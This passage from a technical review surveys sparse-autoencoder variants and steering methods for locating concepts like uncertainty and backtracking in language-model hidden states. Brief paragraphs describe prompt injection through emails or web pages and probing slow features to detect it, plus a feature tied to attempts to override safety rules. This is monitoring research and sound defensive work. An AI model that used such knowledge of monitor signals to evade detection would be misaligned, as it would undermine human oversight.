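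Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that using this sum amounts to assuming both that the features at different tokens are independent and that a state needs about as many features late in a text as early in it. Real hidden states fit neither assumption. The states of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's state, and states later in the text occupied more dimensions.

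Several groups have therefore redesigned the SAE. Some new versions still describe every token, while others produce one description for a whole reasoning step, passage or reply.

### Features that change slowly

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep one description per token but divide the features into a "high-level" 20% and a "low-level" 80%. The loss has a reconstruction error for the high-level features alone and another for all the features together. A third term, which affects only the high-level features, compares neighbouring tokens. For each text in a training batch it is

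−ln [exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σ exp s(zₜ, z′)]

where zₜ holds the high-level activations at token t, s is cosine similarity, and z′ runs over the previous-token activations of every text in the batch. The full loss also includes the same comparison in the other direction.

Suppose a batch contains two texts. If zₜ has a similarity of 0.9 with the previous token in its own text and 0.1 with the one in the other text, the term is 0.37. If the features never changed, both similarities would be 1 and the term would rise to 0.69. To keep the term low, the SAE therefore needs features that stay similar within a text but differ between texts.

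Bhalla and colleagues tested the features on exam questions, using probes to predict the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAE clearly beat two ordinary SAEs on the first two tasks and lost little or nothing on the third. In Gemma 2 2B it explained 75% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 75% and 76% for the ordinary SAEs, so the extra term barely affected reconstruction.

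Comparing tokens with more distant ones made the features worse at capturing syntax. When Bhalla and colleagues used a random earlier token in Pythia-160m instead of the previous one, performance fell by 10 points on part of speech and by 2 on subject matter. It rose by 11 points on identifying the question, which means the features became better at recognizing a particular passage.

This is a reason for caution when using these features to locate uncertainty. The third term favours whatever distinguishes one text from the others in the batch. Topic usually does that better than doubt, which can come and go within a sentence. In "One inspector passed the bridge. The other closed it", a feature for conflicting evidence should change abruptly at "closed", but the training discourages abrupt changes. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, some features stayed active after their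 own text had ended. They suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context. If so, these features are accurate about the hidden state but misleading about the words at that position.

### A timescale for each feature

Deciding in advance which features should change slowly may not be necessary. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training determine how long each feature lasts. Each feature j has an ordinary sparse activation a and a running state h:

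hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The SAE reconstructs the hidden state from h, and it learns λⱼ, a number between 0 and 0.999, along with everything else. If carrying a feature forward helps to reconstruct later tokens, training raises its λ. This is what happens when a feature activates once with a strength of 10:

| λ | State at that token | State 10 tokens later | Tokens until it halves |
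|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 693 |

A slow feature changes little after a single activation but builds up if the activation recurs, so it captures a topic or a sustained tone better than one doubtful remark.

Most of the learned features were fast, and a small number were slow. The Persistent SAE reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs, explaining 73% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, the same as the best of them. Its running state has more non-zero entries than a standard SAE's activations, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but its reconstruction stayed within the range of standard SAEs when Luo and colleagues limited the state to 20 non-zero entries per token.

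Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature in the slowest 1% and the fastest 50%, then tried to predict the feature's activations from that explanation. Its predictions scored 0.89 for Gemma's fast features and 0.79 for the slow ones. The fast features often responded to letters, fragments of words or grammatical patterns, while the slow ones more often reflected broad subjects. On a sequence of exam questions that switched between subjects, a probe on the slowest features identified the current subject almost as well as a probe on features chosen using subject labels.

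Part of this persistence depends on context beyond the sentence. Luo and colleagues found that in standard SAEs, later hidden states stay aligned with a feature's direction after the feature has activated. The alignment faded faster in artificial documents made of intact sentences from different documents, so a single sentence is too short to account for everything a feature's direction carries.

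The most practical test was detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text and applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs detected injections best at the start but fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slow features kept a clearer signal. This makes slow features useful for monitoring, but it also means that a high slow-feature reading can come from text hundreds of tokens earlier.

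Bhalla and colleagues found that the high-level features of Temporal SAEs changed more smoothly than the low-level ones in both Pythia and Gemma. In Pythia, the high-level features scored 0.09 and the low-level ones 0.17, where lower means smoother. In their own comparison with Temporal SAEs, Luo and colleagues found the same order in Gemma but the opposite in Pythia, where they measured 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level ones. Assigning features to a high-level group apparently doesn't guarantee that they will behave as intended.

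### What the context predicts and what is new

Information that persists can also get in the way, if we want to know what a particular word or sentence adds. Lubana and colleagues divide each hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

xₜ = predictable part + novel part

A learned attention mechanism estimates the predictable part of each state from earlier states, and a sparse set of features describes the remaining, novel part. The method assumes that only the novel parts are independent from token to token, which is much more plausible than assuming this of whole states. In experiments, the predictable part divided stories into events and followed the correct reading of garden-path sentences, whose openings mislead the reader, such as "The old man the boat".

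The second inspector's verdict should have a large novel part, because the first verdict doesn't determine it. But any surprising word should too, so novelty alone can't indicate a conflict. The method also has a large attention module, which Luo and colleagues estimate adds about a billion parameters to a dictionary for which their own method adds 16,000. They report that the method reconstructs hidden states less accurately with an equivalent budget.

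Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, apply a similar idea to whole steps of reasoning, which they separate at punctuation or line breaks. An encoder reads the earlier steps and the current one, and compresses the result into a sparse vector ĥ. A decoder receives the earlier steps and ĥ, and has to write out the current step. The loss is

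−(1/L) Σ ln P(token i | earlier steps, ĥ, tokens before i) + λ‖ĥ‖₁

where L is the number of tokens in the step, and ‖ĥ‖₁ is the sum of the activations. Because the decoder can already see the earlier steps, ĥ only needs to contain what is new. If the step reuses a number, for instance, ĥ can indicate which number to copy without storing it again.

In principle, this suits a conflict between statements, since a contradiction is something that the second statement adds to the first. Yang and colleagues tested correctness and logical coherence instead, using classifiers on the features. These are the accuracies in per cent on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500:

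| | Correctness, GSM8K | Correctness, MATH-500 | Logicality, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 70.5 | 70.7 | 55.1 |
| Token SAE, last token | 72.4 | 86.8 | 60.6 |
| Token SAE, tokens combined | 74.4 | 86.9 | 67.4 |
| Step SAE based on Qwen | 78.6 | 82.7 | 76.6 |
| Step SAE based on Llama | 80.6 | 86.2 | 71.9 |

The step SAEs did better in two of the three columns, but a token SAE was best at judging correctness on the harder problems. The step SAEs' largest advantage was in predicting a step's length and first token. The decoder needs ĥ to contain both in order to rewrite the step, so this advantage is less impressive than it looks.

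Yang and colleagues' encoder reads the finished step, so their experiment can't show that language models have partial information about whether a step is correct before writing it, as they suggest. The encoder and decoder also start as copies of small language models and are then trained further, so ĥ may contain distinctions that were absent from the original model.

### One description for a passage

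*Beyond Token Scale*, a study from September 2026, gives one description to a whole passage of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The researchers averaged the hidden states from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over each passage. They trained on pairs of neighbouring passages from the same document, A and B, with averages μ_A and μ_B, and compared different training targets.

The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average it receives:

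‖ŷ(μ_A) − μ_A‖²

The Cross-Chunk SAE has to predict the neighbour's average, in both directions:

½ (‖ŷ(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖ŷ(μ_B) − μ_A‖²)

Here ŷ is the SAE's output. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines the two targets. Every loss also has a small term that revives inactive features. The model processed the two chunks separately, so the states in A contained no information from B.

Mean-Chunk has to reproduce an average that still contains traces of frequent words and formatting, while Cross-Chunk benefits only from information that helps to predict the neighbouring chunk, such as a shared subject. A separate predictor without a sparsity limit explained 68% of the variance in the neighbouring averages, so even this predictor failed to explain about a third of what distinguishes one chunk from another.

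All the SAEs had 65,536 features and were trained on the same billion tokens of text. On average, a token SAE had 128 active features for each token, while a chunk SAE had 128 for a whole chunk of about 200 tokens.

The researchers sampled 1,000 features from each SAE to see how many represent more than wording, and showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a meaning or function that no surface pattern could explain. 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK, a standard token SAE. Averaging makes such features more common, but they are still a minority.

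In a retrieval test, each SAE had to match a query passage to another passage from the same document among 749 candidates. The correct passage shared at most a tenth of its vocabulary with the query. It ranked in the top five in 77.0% of cases for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token SAEs. Cross-Chunk had an advantage because it was trained to predict one part of a document from another. It also did best at sorting scientific papers into eight fields, with 82.9% accuracy on papers from later years.

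Both tasks mainly depend on a passage's topic. Two passages about the same bridge belong together even if only one writer is certain the bridge is safe. A feature active in both passages would help with retrieval but not with detecting uncertainty.

### Backtracking without "wait"

The study's reasoning experiment tested more directly whether the features represent a concept or a cue. It covered five relations: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote 500 passages of roughly 280 to 420 words for each relation. The researchers used 400 of each set to select one feature for that relation and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that it gave false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary documents.

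DeepSeek then wrote two new passages for each test passage. One kept the relation but removed the cue words, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking without "wait". Cue-free recall is the share of these passages that the feature detects. The other kept cue words but removed the relation, and cue-only rejection is the share of these that the feature does not flag.

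For backtracking, cue-free recall was 66% for Mean-Chunk and under 5% for both token SAEs. Since the thresholds allowed 5% false alarms, the token features did no better than features unrelated to backtracking would. The Temporal SAE did best on the unedited passages, however, so its features detected backtracking well as long as the familiar words were present.

The study also averages cue-free recall and cue-only rejection over the five relations. The average was 46.6% for BatchTopK, 25.9% for the Temporal SAE, and 59.2% to 64.0% for three versions of Joint-Chunk. A feature that never activated would score 50%, with no recall and perfect rejection, so Joint-Chunk's advantage is moderate. The Temporal SAE's low score shows that its features missed passages without cues and often responded to cues alone, much as Ma and colleagues found when they inserted tokens into ordinary text.

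The test was harder for the token SAEs by design. The cue-free passages left out the words that had most activated their features, and the cue-only passages contained those words. The researchers did not identify and remove whatever had activated Mean-Chunk's feature. They argue that this design reflects practical use, in which people want to find reasoning that lacks the usual words. That is reasonable, but a symmetrical test would probably narrow the gap between 66% and 5%.

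Scoring also contributed, because a token feature's score for a document was its highest activation at any token, which made it sensitive to single words. When the researchers first averaged BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, the two changes together raised its rejection of cue-only passages about backtracking by 24 points but lowered its recall on the original passages by 31 points.

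Topic is less likely to explain this result than the retrieval test's result. The cue-only passages kept the topic, people and setting of the originals, so a feature that responded only to these would have activated on the cue-only passages too. A shared style could still explain the result, because the same language model wrote all the passages. A related model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the feature descriptions, which is another reason to repeat the experiment with texts written by people.

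The study also doesn't show that a sentence is the right unit. The two sentences about the inspectors have about 11 tokens, a third of the shortest chunk. The reasoning passages were meant to spread each relation over at least two stretches of 128 tokens. Every SAE was trained on all five chunk lengths together, so the results don't show how the benefit changes with length.

### A whole turn at once

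Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, take the average over an entire turn of a conversation, meaning everything the user or the assistant says before the other replies. If x̄ is the average state, the loss is simply

‖x̄ − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x̄. They trained on conversations processed by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) also trains an SAE on averaged states, from reasoning prompts in the much smaller GPT-2 Medium.

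A faint signal present in every hidden state might never rank among the 128 strongest features at any single token, but it could in the average, because averaging cancels out much of the competing detail.

To measure this gain, Der and colleagues had Claude summarize each turn under 24 headings, including topic, tone and certainty. Claude then judged which of two lists of feature descriptions covered the summary more completely, and chose the turn-averaged features in 87.9% of their comparisons. But when the judge had to match a feature list to the right turn among ten, the maximum activations of an ordinary token SAE did better, giving the right answer 95.0% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the turn-averaged features. Averaging gives a fuller general description but loses details that make a text unique.

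The size of the first advantage depends on the judge. In a separate check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the turn-averaged features won 83.1% of comparisons when the model wrote its answer freely, but 49.1% when the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer. With Claude Haiku 4.5, supplying the beginning raised the win rate from 62.7% to 82.7%. A language model also wrote the feature descriptions, and it was shown whole turns for the turn-averaged SAE but highlighted tokens for the token SAE. When text similarity replaced the judge, the turn-averaged features still won, but by a small margin, scoring 0.663 against 0.647 for the token SAE's summed activations.

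A feature's description can easily be more specific than the evidence supports, as one example from Der and colleagues shows. An assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE has an active feature described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", and Der and colleagues conclude that it identifies the error. The examples they give for this feature are all wrong answers to such puzzles. If the model usually gets these puzzles wrong, a feature for the type of puzzle would look the same as a feature for the error. Running the SAE on the correct answer, 88, would help distinguish the two.

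Averaging over turns makes long conversations much easier to analyse. An attribution graph traces how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and to the output. With 128 features in each of four layers, the graph for a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens needs about 128,000 nodes at token level but only about 5,000 at turn level. In one 14-turn conversation, Der and colleagues traced a repetitive, degenerate reply to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to earlier turns about nuclear weapons and AI safety. The token SAE had no comparable feature. However, the researchers selected the conversation and assembled the final graph by hand.

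A more systematic test used a system prompt with twelve paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each relevant to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose for every question, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn-averaged features and 0.4 to 1.9 with token features. The smaller, turn-averaged graph identified the right paragraph about as well as the larger token graph, but it can't identify individual words within the paragraph. Turn-averaged features also explained less of the model's computation than token features on both of the study's overall measures.

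### What an average cannot preserve

Shuffling the hidden states within a chunk would not change their average, μ, or any feature computed from it. The states already reflect the order of the words, so a Mean-Chunk feature can still respond to a sequence of events, but it can't show where in the chunk they happened.

Chunk SAEs dilute short events, as mean pooling does, and can lose them altogether because they average before selecting features, while token SAEs select first. Suppose a feature needs a strength of 1 to be kept, and a single "may" gives it 10. A token SAE keeps the 10 at that token. A chunk SAE averages it with zeros from the other 31 tokens and discards the resulting 0.31. Real SAEs keep the strongest features rather than using a fixed threshold of 1, but the order of operations is the same.

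Chunk boundaries can also split up conflicting evidence. In *Beyond Token Scale*, the model processes each chunk separately, so if two inspectors' verdicts fall in different chunks, no hidden state in either chunk can represent their disagreement. A longer chunk containing both verdicts would solve this, but it would also dilute whatever the model represents only briefly at the second verdict.

### Can one dictionary keep both levels?

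Der and colleagues also tried to train features for single tokens and whole turns together. Their nested SAE has an inner half and an outer half, with the loss

Σ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + α‖x̄ − x̂_inner‖²

All the features together reconstruct each token's state, while the inner half alone has to reconstruct the average. In their decoupled version, one SAE describes x̄ and a separate one describes what is left at each token, xₜ − x̄. The table gives the squared reconstruction error as a share of the squared length of the states, so an SAE that always returned zero would score 1:

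| Design | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE could not usefully reconstruct single tokens. The nested SAE came close to the specialist at both levels, and it explained more of the model's computation in the attribution graphs than either specialist. Its descriptions were less successful. With summed activations, it won only 31.5% of the comparisons for coverage, and about 99% of its 128 highest-ranked features came from the inner half, so the token-level features hardly appeared in the lists.

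Keeping both levels doesn't necessarily show where a concept occurs. In the decoupled version, a turn-level feature contributes the same amount at every token, so it can't locate the concept within the turn. The nested version can compute an inner feature's activation at each token, so it could locate the concept. But the extra loss term constrains only the average activation, which a feature could match by activating strongly at one token or weakly at all of them.

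A Persistent SAE offers the clearest route back to a position. Its running state is a weighted sum of past activations:

h(t) = (1 − λ) × [a(t) + λa(t − 1) + λ²a(t − 2) + …]

We can therefore calculate how much each earlier token contributed to a slow feature's current value. For a prompt injection, this might let us trace a warning back to the email that caused it, even if the warning came 300 tokens later.

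A feature learned from longer spans may still not activate on the tokens a reader would mark. Luo and colleagues found that fast features activate more often than expected on nouns, and slow features on punctuation and conjunctions. They relate this to evidence that models gather context at such tokens. A slow feature for doubt might therefore activate on the full stop after "The other closed it", where the model has both verdicts available, rather than on either verdict. Neither they nor Der and colleagues compared where their features activate with spans marked by people, and none of these SAEs has been tested on uncertainty with the cue words removed.

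## Does it matter at which token one intervenes?

A feature that activates on the full stop after "The other closed it" might help the model use the inspectors' disagreement, or it might be a by-product that no later computation depends on. A probe can't distinguish these cases, but steering or patching might.

A model might not use a concept at the position where a probe can read it, for at least two reasons. First, attention copies information forward, and later tokens may take it from the original position instead of the copy. This may be why Merin could read a country at the last token of a prompt but couldn't change the answer by replacing the state there. Second, the model may have already used the concept. For example, once a model has written an answer, changing its representation of doubt about that answer can't change what it wrote.

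In a steering experiment, researchers choose both the tokens from which they compute the direction and the tokens at which they add it. Several of the experiments below vary only the first choice.

### Tracing a fact to the last token of a name

Causal tracing looks for the hidden states that a model relies on to recall a fact:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
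2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that the model can't recognize the name.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state to its recorded value and measure how much of the probability returns.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied this to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name ("le" in "Space Needle"), brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

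Meng and colleagues also restored the model's components separately. At the last token of the name, the feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own, recovered up to 6.6 points, while attention recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They therefore proposed that the feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name. A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), found a similar pattern in GPT-J. It also found that attention had a strong effect in the earliest layers, where the model probably assembles the name from its tokens.

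Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit, although it had seemed natural to edit a fact by changing the weights of the feed-forward layers where tracing had located it. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little effect.

Tracing tests whether a state carries enough information to repair a damaged run, while editing tests whether a change can override what the rest of the model contributes. If several layers in a row add to the same hidden state, a large enough edit to any of them could change the total, even if a different layer normally supplies the fact.

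This result shows that finding where a state matters in one kind of experiment doesn't guarantee that another kind of intervention will work there. The result is about layers, so it doesn't show that the last token of the name is the wrong position.

### Learning where to intervene

Researchers often simply assume that the last token of a name is the right place. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a separate network to choose the tokens instead. It receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the hidden states for two prompts, for example "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It pairs a token in one prompt with a token in the other, here "nna" with "Paris", and selects a set of directions that should contain the country. The method then changes the state at "nna":

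new state = h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

Here h is the state at "nna", h′ is the state at "Paris", and the rows of R are the 128 selected directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The formula replaces the part of h that lies along these directions with the corresponding part of h′ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the directions contain the country and the model uses it at that token, the model should continue "Vienna is in" with "France".

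Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with RAVEL, a benchmark for separating the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. The score averages how often an intervention changes the attribute it targets and how often it leaves another attribute unchanged.

| Choice of token | All five types | Cities | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the last token of the name or word | 76.0 | 66.9 | 77.0 |
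| Learned, with separate rules for the two prompts | 84.7 | 82.4 | 96.0 |
| Learned, with the same rule for both prompts | 76.9 | 83.9 | 62.6 |

Learning the positions helped most for cities and verbs, and made almost no difference for Nobel laureates. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the new method also adapts its directions to each case, while the older method learns fixed ones.

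When the network used separate rules for the two prompts, it took information from one position and inserted it at a different one. For city names of three tokens, it took the attribute from the last token in at least 95% of cases but usually inserted it at the second-to-last. In prompts written in the JSON data format, it often inserted the attribute at punctuation in the late layers. When it used the same rule for both prompts, it chose the last token of the name for both taking and inserting, and scored slightly higher on cities. The unusual insertion positions are therefore not necessary for good performance, at least on cities.

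A powerful search can also find positions where interventions work but which the model doesn't normally use. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and one of their comparisons illustrates it. Their training penalizes matching one token with many. They trained versions with no penalty, a moderate one and an excessive one. All three scored about 94% when the network could spread an intervention over many tokens, so the success rate alone could not show which version's locations to trust. One version altered most of the tokens in the prompt, and another blended all the hidden states together. Only the moderate version still worked when each token could be matched with at most one other.

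### Steering with labelled sentences

Names have obvious candidate tokens, but a behaviour such as doubting one's own reasoning can take up a whole sentence. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, therefore started from labelled stretches of text. They collected reasoning on 500 tasks from small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o then labelled the behaviour in each part of the reasoning, including:

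- uncertainty estimation, where the model states how sure it is of its reasoning
- backtracking, where it abandons its approach for another
- example testing, where it tries out a hypothesis on a specific case
- adding knowledge, where it brings in outside facts

For each label, they averaged the hidden states over the token just before the labelled text and up to ten tokens of the text itself. They included the preceding token because the model's computation there determines whether the behaviour begins. They then subtracted the average state over the whole dataset to get the steering direction.

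They chose the layer by estimating how much adding the direction just before a labelled passage would change the model's next-token probabilities. They excluded early layers whose directions mostly matched the vectors of particular tokens, since those directions were likely to represent words rather than behaviours. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they chose layer 12 for all four behaviours.

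On 50 new tasks, adding the uncertainty direction increased the share of text that expressed uncertainty, and subtracting it reduced the share. Backtracking and example testing responded in the same way. A direction averaged over the beginning of a labelled passage can therefore control expressed uncertainty without anyone choosing a particular word in advance. The label covers only what the model writes, so it doesn't measure whether the model also became less sure of its answer. The average also includes both the moment of decision and the wording that follows, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them made the direction work.

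In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed directions for backtracking from tokens at different distances from its start, using the same 8-billion-parameter model. The directions that steered the model best came from about 13 to 8 tokens before the start, usually near the beginning of the previous sentence. Directions taken where the backtracking began were less effective.

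The direction does more than make the model more likely to write "wait". Ward and colleagues computed it from the original Llama model, before its training in reasoning, and found no significant match with the output vectors for tokens containing "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers matched those words but steered less well. The direction from the original model produced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as one computed from the reasoning model itself, but neither made the original model backtrack. The original model therefore seems to represent something that later training connected to backtracking.

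The direction worked poorly as a probe for backtracking. It was active at many tokens, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger the behaviour. If so, a strong push along this direction could be enough to cause backtracking, even though reading it alone would often give the wrong prediction.

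They measured backtracking crudely, by counting how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", after checking that these words were an acceptable indicator of it. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though the backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect. Because they added the direction throughout the model's output, the experiment shows which earlier tokens provide a good direction, but not at which token the model is most sensitive to it.

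### False detections or chance?

Searching for cue words is an easy way to find backtracking and reflection in a long piece of reasoning, but it isn't clear how many of the passages it finds are suitable for building a steering direction. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) examined 541 paragraphs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning that contained expressions such as "wait", "verify" or "alternatively". For each paragraph, they had the model continue its reasoning ten times from the point where the paragraph began, for up to 128 tokens each time. They then used keywords again to count how many continuations contained a reflection or a change of strategy.

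On average, the behaviour recurred in 16.7% of the continuations. It never recurred for 292 paragraphs (54%), recurred in one to seven of the ten continuations for 213 (39%), and recurred in at least eight for 36 (6.7%). Zhuang and colleagues call a paragraph unstable if the behaviour recurs in fewer than eight continuations, so their figure of 93.3% unstable paragraphs includes the 213 for which it sometimes recurred.

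They argue that most of the keyword matches were coincidences and not real instances of the behaviour, but the regeneration test doesn't establish this. If a model reflects on its work in 16.7% of continuations, a keyword match on a paragraph where it does reflect is still correct, even though reflection was unlikely.

A behaviour that doesn't recur in any continuation may still have had some chance of occurring. If its true probability is 5%, ten continuations will all miss it 60% of the time. False detections, where the original paragraph contains "wait" but no reflection, are a separate problem. Counting them would require reading the original paragraphs, not generating new ones.

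Timing also matters, because Zhuang and colleagues regenerated from just before the paragraph but recorded the hidden state at its first token. If that token is "Wait", the state already reflects it, however unlikely it was beforehand. The regeneration score measures how strongly the earlier text led to the behaviour, not whether the behaviour is present in the recorded state.

Their probe results fit either interpretation. A probe trained to recognize the paragraphs with keywords had an average confidence of 94% for the most stable paragraphs and 72% for the least stable. So even the unstable paragraphs tended to look different from ordinary calculation, but the probe might have been detecting only a cue word at the start.

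Unstable paragraphs could still make a poor basis for steering. Zhuang and colleagues model the state as

h = zδ + context + noise

where δ is the direction of the behaviour, and z is 1 if the model is committed to it and 0 otherwise. If z is 1 with an average probability of 0.167, an average over all 541 paragraphs contains only 0.167δ. Among the 36 stable paragraphs the average probability is about 0.9, so the signal is 5.4 times as strong. But an average of 36 states is also noisier than an average of 541. With independent noise, the ratio is √(541/36) = 3.9, so the signal improves only about 1.4 times relative to the noise.

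Filtering did help. An earlier method, SEAL, computes its direction from all the keyword paragraphs and subtracts it to reduce unproductive reflection. On MATH-500, it reached an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 60.8% without steering. Zhuang and colleagues reached 78.4% by keeping only the stable paragraphs and also removing directions related to the content of the questions. These are the results when they tested the two changes separately, with at most 1,024 tokens per answer instead of 4,096:

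| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% |
| All keyword paragraphs (SEAL) | 42.6% |
| Question content removed | 44.2% |
| Only stable paragraphs | 49.6% |
| Both changes | 50.4% |

Most of the gain came from the filter. Random selections of 36 paragraphs averaged 42.5%, so the gain did not come from having fewer examples. However, Zhuang and colleagues chose the threshold of eight in ten by comparing accuracies on MATH-500 itself, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new questions.

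Accuracy also depends heavily on finishing within the token limit. Without steering, the model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 18.2% when the limit dropped to 1,024 tokens, so any intervention that shortens its reasoning has an advantage. The improvement shows that stable paragraphs provide a more useful direction for this purpose, but not that the other paragraphs contained no reflection.

Stability filtering may work for a similar reason to Ward and colleagues' use of earlier tokens. If a behaviour recurs almost every time, its cause must already be in the preceding text, so the state at the start of the paragraph is more likely to contain it.

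### Before and after a fork

Regeneration can also be applied at every token to find where a model settles on its answer. Bigelow and colleagues developed this method, called Forking Paths Analysis. At each position of a response, they take the likeliest next tokens, let the model continue several times from each, and record the final answers. The probability of an answer A at that position is

o(A) = Σ p(w) × (share of continuations after w that end in A)

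where the sum runs over the next tokens w. Suppose the next word is "profit" with a probability of 0.6, after which 90% of continuations end in A, or "loss" with a probability of 0.4, after which 5% do. Then o(A) is 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56. If the model writes "loss", it drops to 0.05 at a single word.

A choice between two phrasings would barely change o(A), even if the next-token entropy were just as high. The entropy of the full set of answer probabilities is in effect the semantic entropy of the final answer, recomputed at each token. This ties a measure based on meaning to a precise token position, but analysing one response requires generating millions of tokens.

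*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used the method to test whether a model is easier to steer before it settles on an answer. In the main example, a shop makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and Llama-3.2 3B has to work out the profit or loss at 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. The model could still reach that answer until the 114th token of its response, where it wrote "loss". Most continuations from there ended in a 3% loss.

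To steer towards an answer, Zur and colleagues compared the states in 500 responses that ended in that answer with the states in 500 that didn't. They computed a direction at each position and kept the one that best separated the two groups, with about 80% accuracy. This direction came from near the end of the response, where the answer had probably already appeared in the text. They then added it from different starting points onwards and sampled ten continuations from each. They measured success as the increase in the share of continuations that reached the target answer.

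In the book example, steering worked fairly well until "loss" and then hardly at all. The best positions for changing the answer thus came before the fork, although the best position for reading it was late.

Zur and colleagues found that steering success across positions had a correlation of 0.57 with the unsteered probability of the target answer, and an average of 0.64 over the four questions they studied. They conclude that a model is easiest to steer when it is least certain, but their correlation uses the probability of one answer, not a measure of uncertainty. In the book example, the right answer became unlikely just as the model became committed, so uncertainty and the answer's probability both predict the same drop in steering success. The correlation also can't hold over the full range of probabilities, because steering could add at most 5 percentage points to a target answer that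 already had a probability of 95%.

Steering that starts at an earlier token also lasts longer, which might explain a gradual decline in success but not a sudden drop at one word. On all four questions, the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten samples, so the experiment covers questions that the model did not already answer consistently.

In a separate test on ten questions, Zur and colleagues trained probes to predict the full set of answer probabilities from the hidden state at each token. The average error (KL divergence) was 0.11 with the model's own states and 0.19 with the states of another model, Gemma-2 2B, given the same text. Always predicting the most likely answer gave 0.85. Much of the information is therefore available from the text alone, but the model's own states seem to add some information about which answers it might still give.

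### Steering uncertainty over a span

Braun and colleagues steered uncertainty using the four U-Space directions described earlier, and tried two spans of tokens in Qwen3.5. In one experiment, they turned off the model's separate reasoning stage and added a direction only while it read the question. In the other, they added it over 50 tokens in the middle of the reasoning. The steering started at a token the model had already written, so the steered and unsteered runs were identical up to that point.

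Both interventions could make the model hesitate. Steering the question along any one of the four directions affected the answer, even on simple questions. Adding the ambiguity direction during the reasoning made the model lose confidence within the chosen window. When only the question was steered, the model wrote its answer without further steering, so the altered states at the question must have influenced what came later, mostly through attention.

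However, the interventions were too broad to identify an important token. Braun and colleagues changed 23 of the model's 64 layers, so a 50-token window covers 1,150 hidden states. They show individual examples at increasing strengths but give no success rate. To show that the location matters, they would need to move the same window to other parts of the reasoning and compare the effects. A random direction of equal strength would also be a useful control, since noise alone made Ward and colleagues' model write "wait" more often.

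### The best direction for reading and for steering

Position isn't the only thing that can differ between reading and changing a concept. Sadeghi and Becker kept the position fixed and compared directions. They started from the difference of means, Δμ, and adjusted it for how much the states vary within each group:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is a table of the variances and covariances within the groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls the adjustment. With a small λ, the direction gives little weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. With a very large λ, it becomes the plain difference of means.

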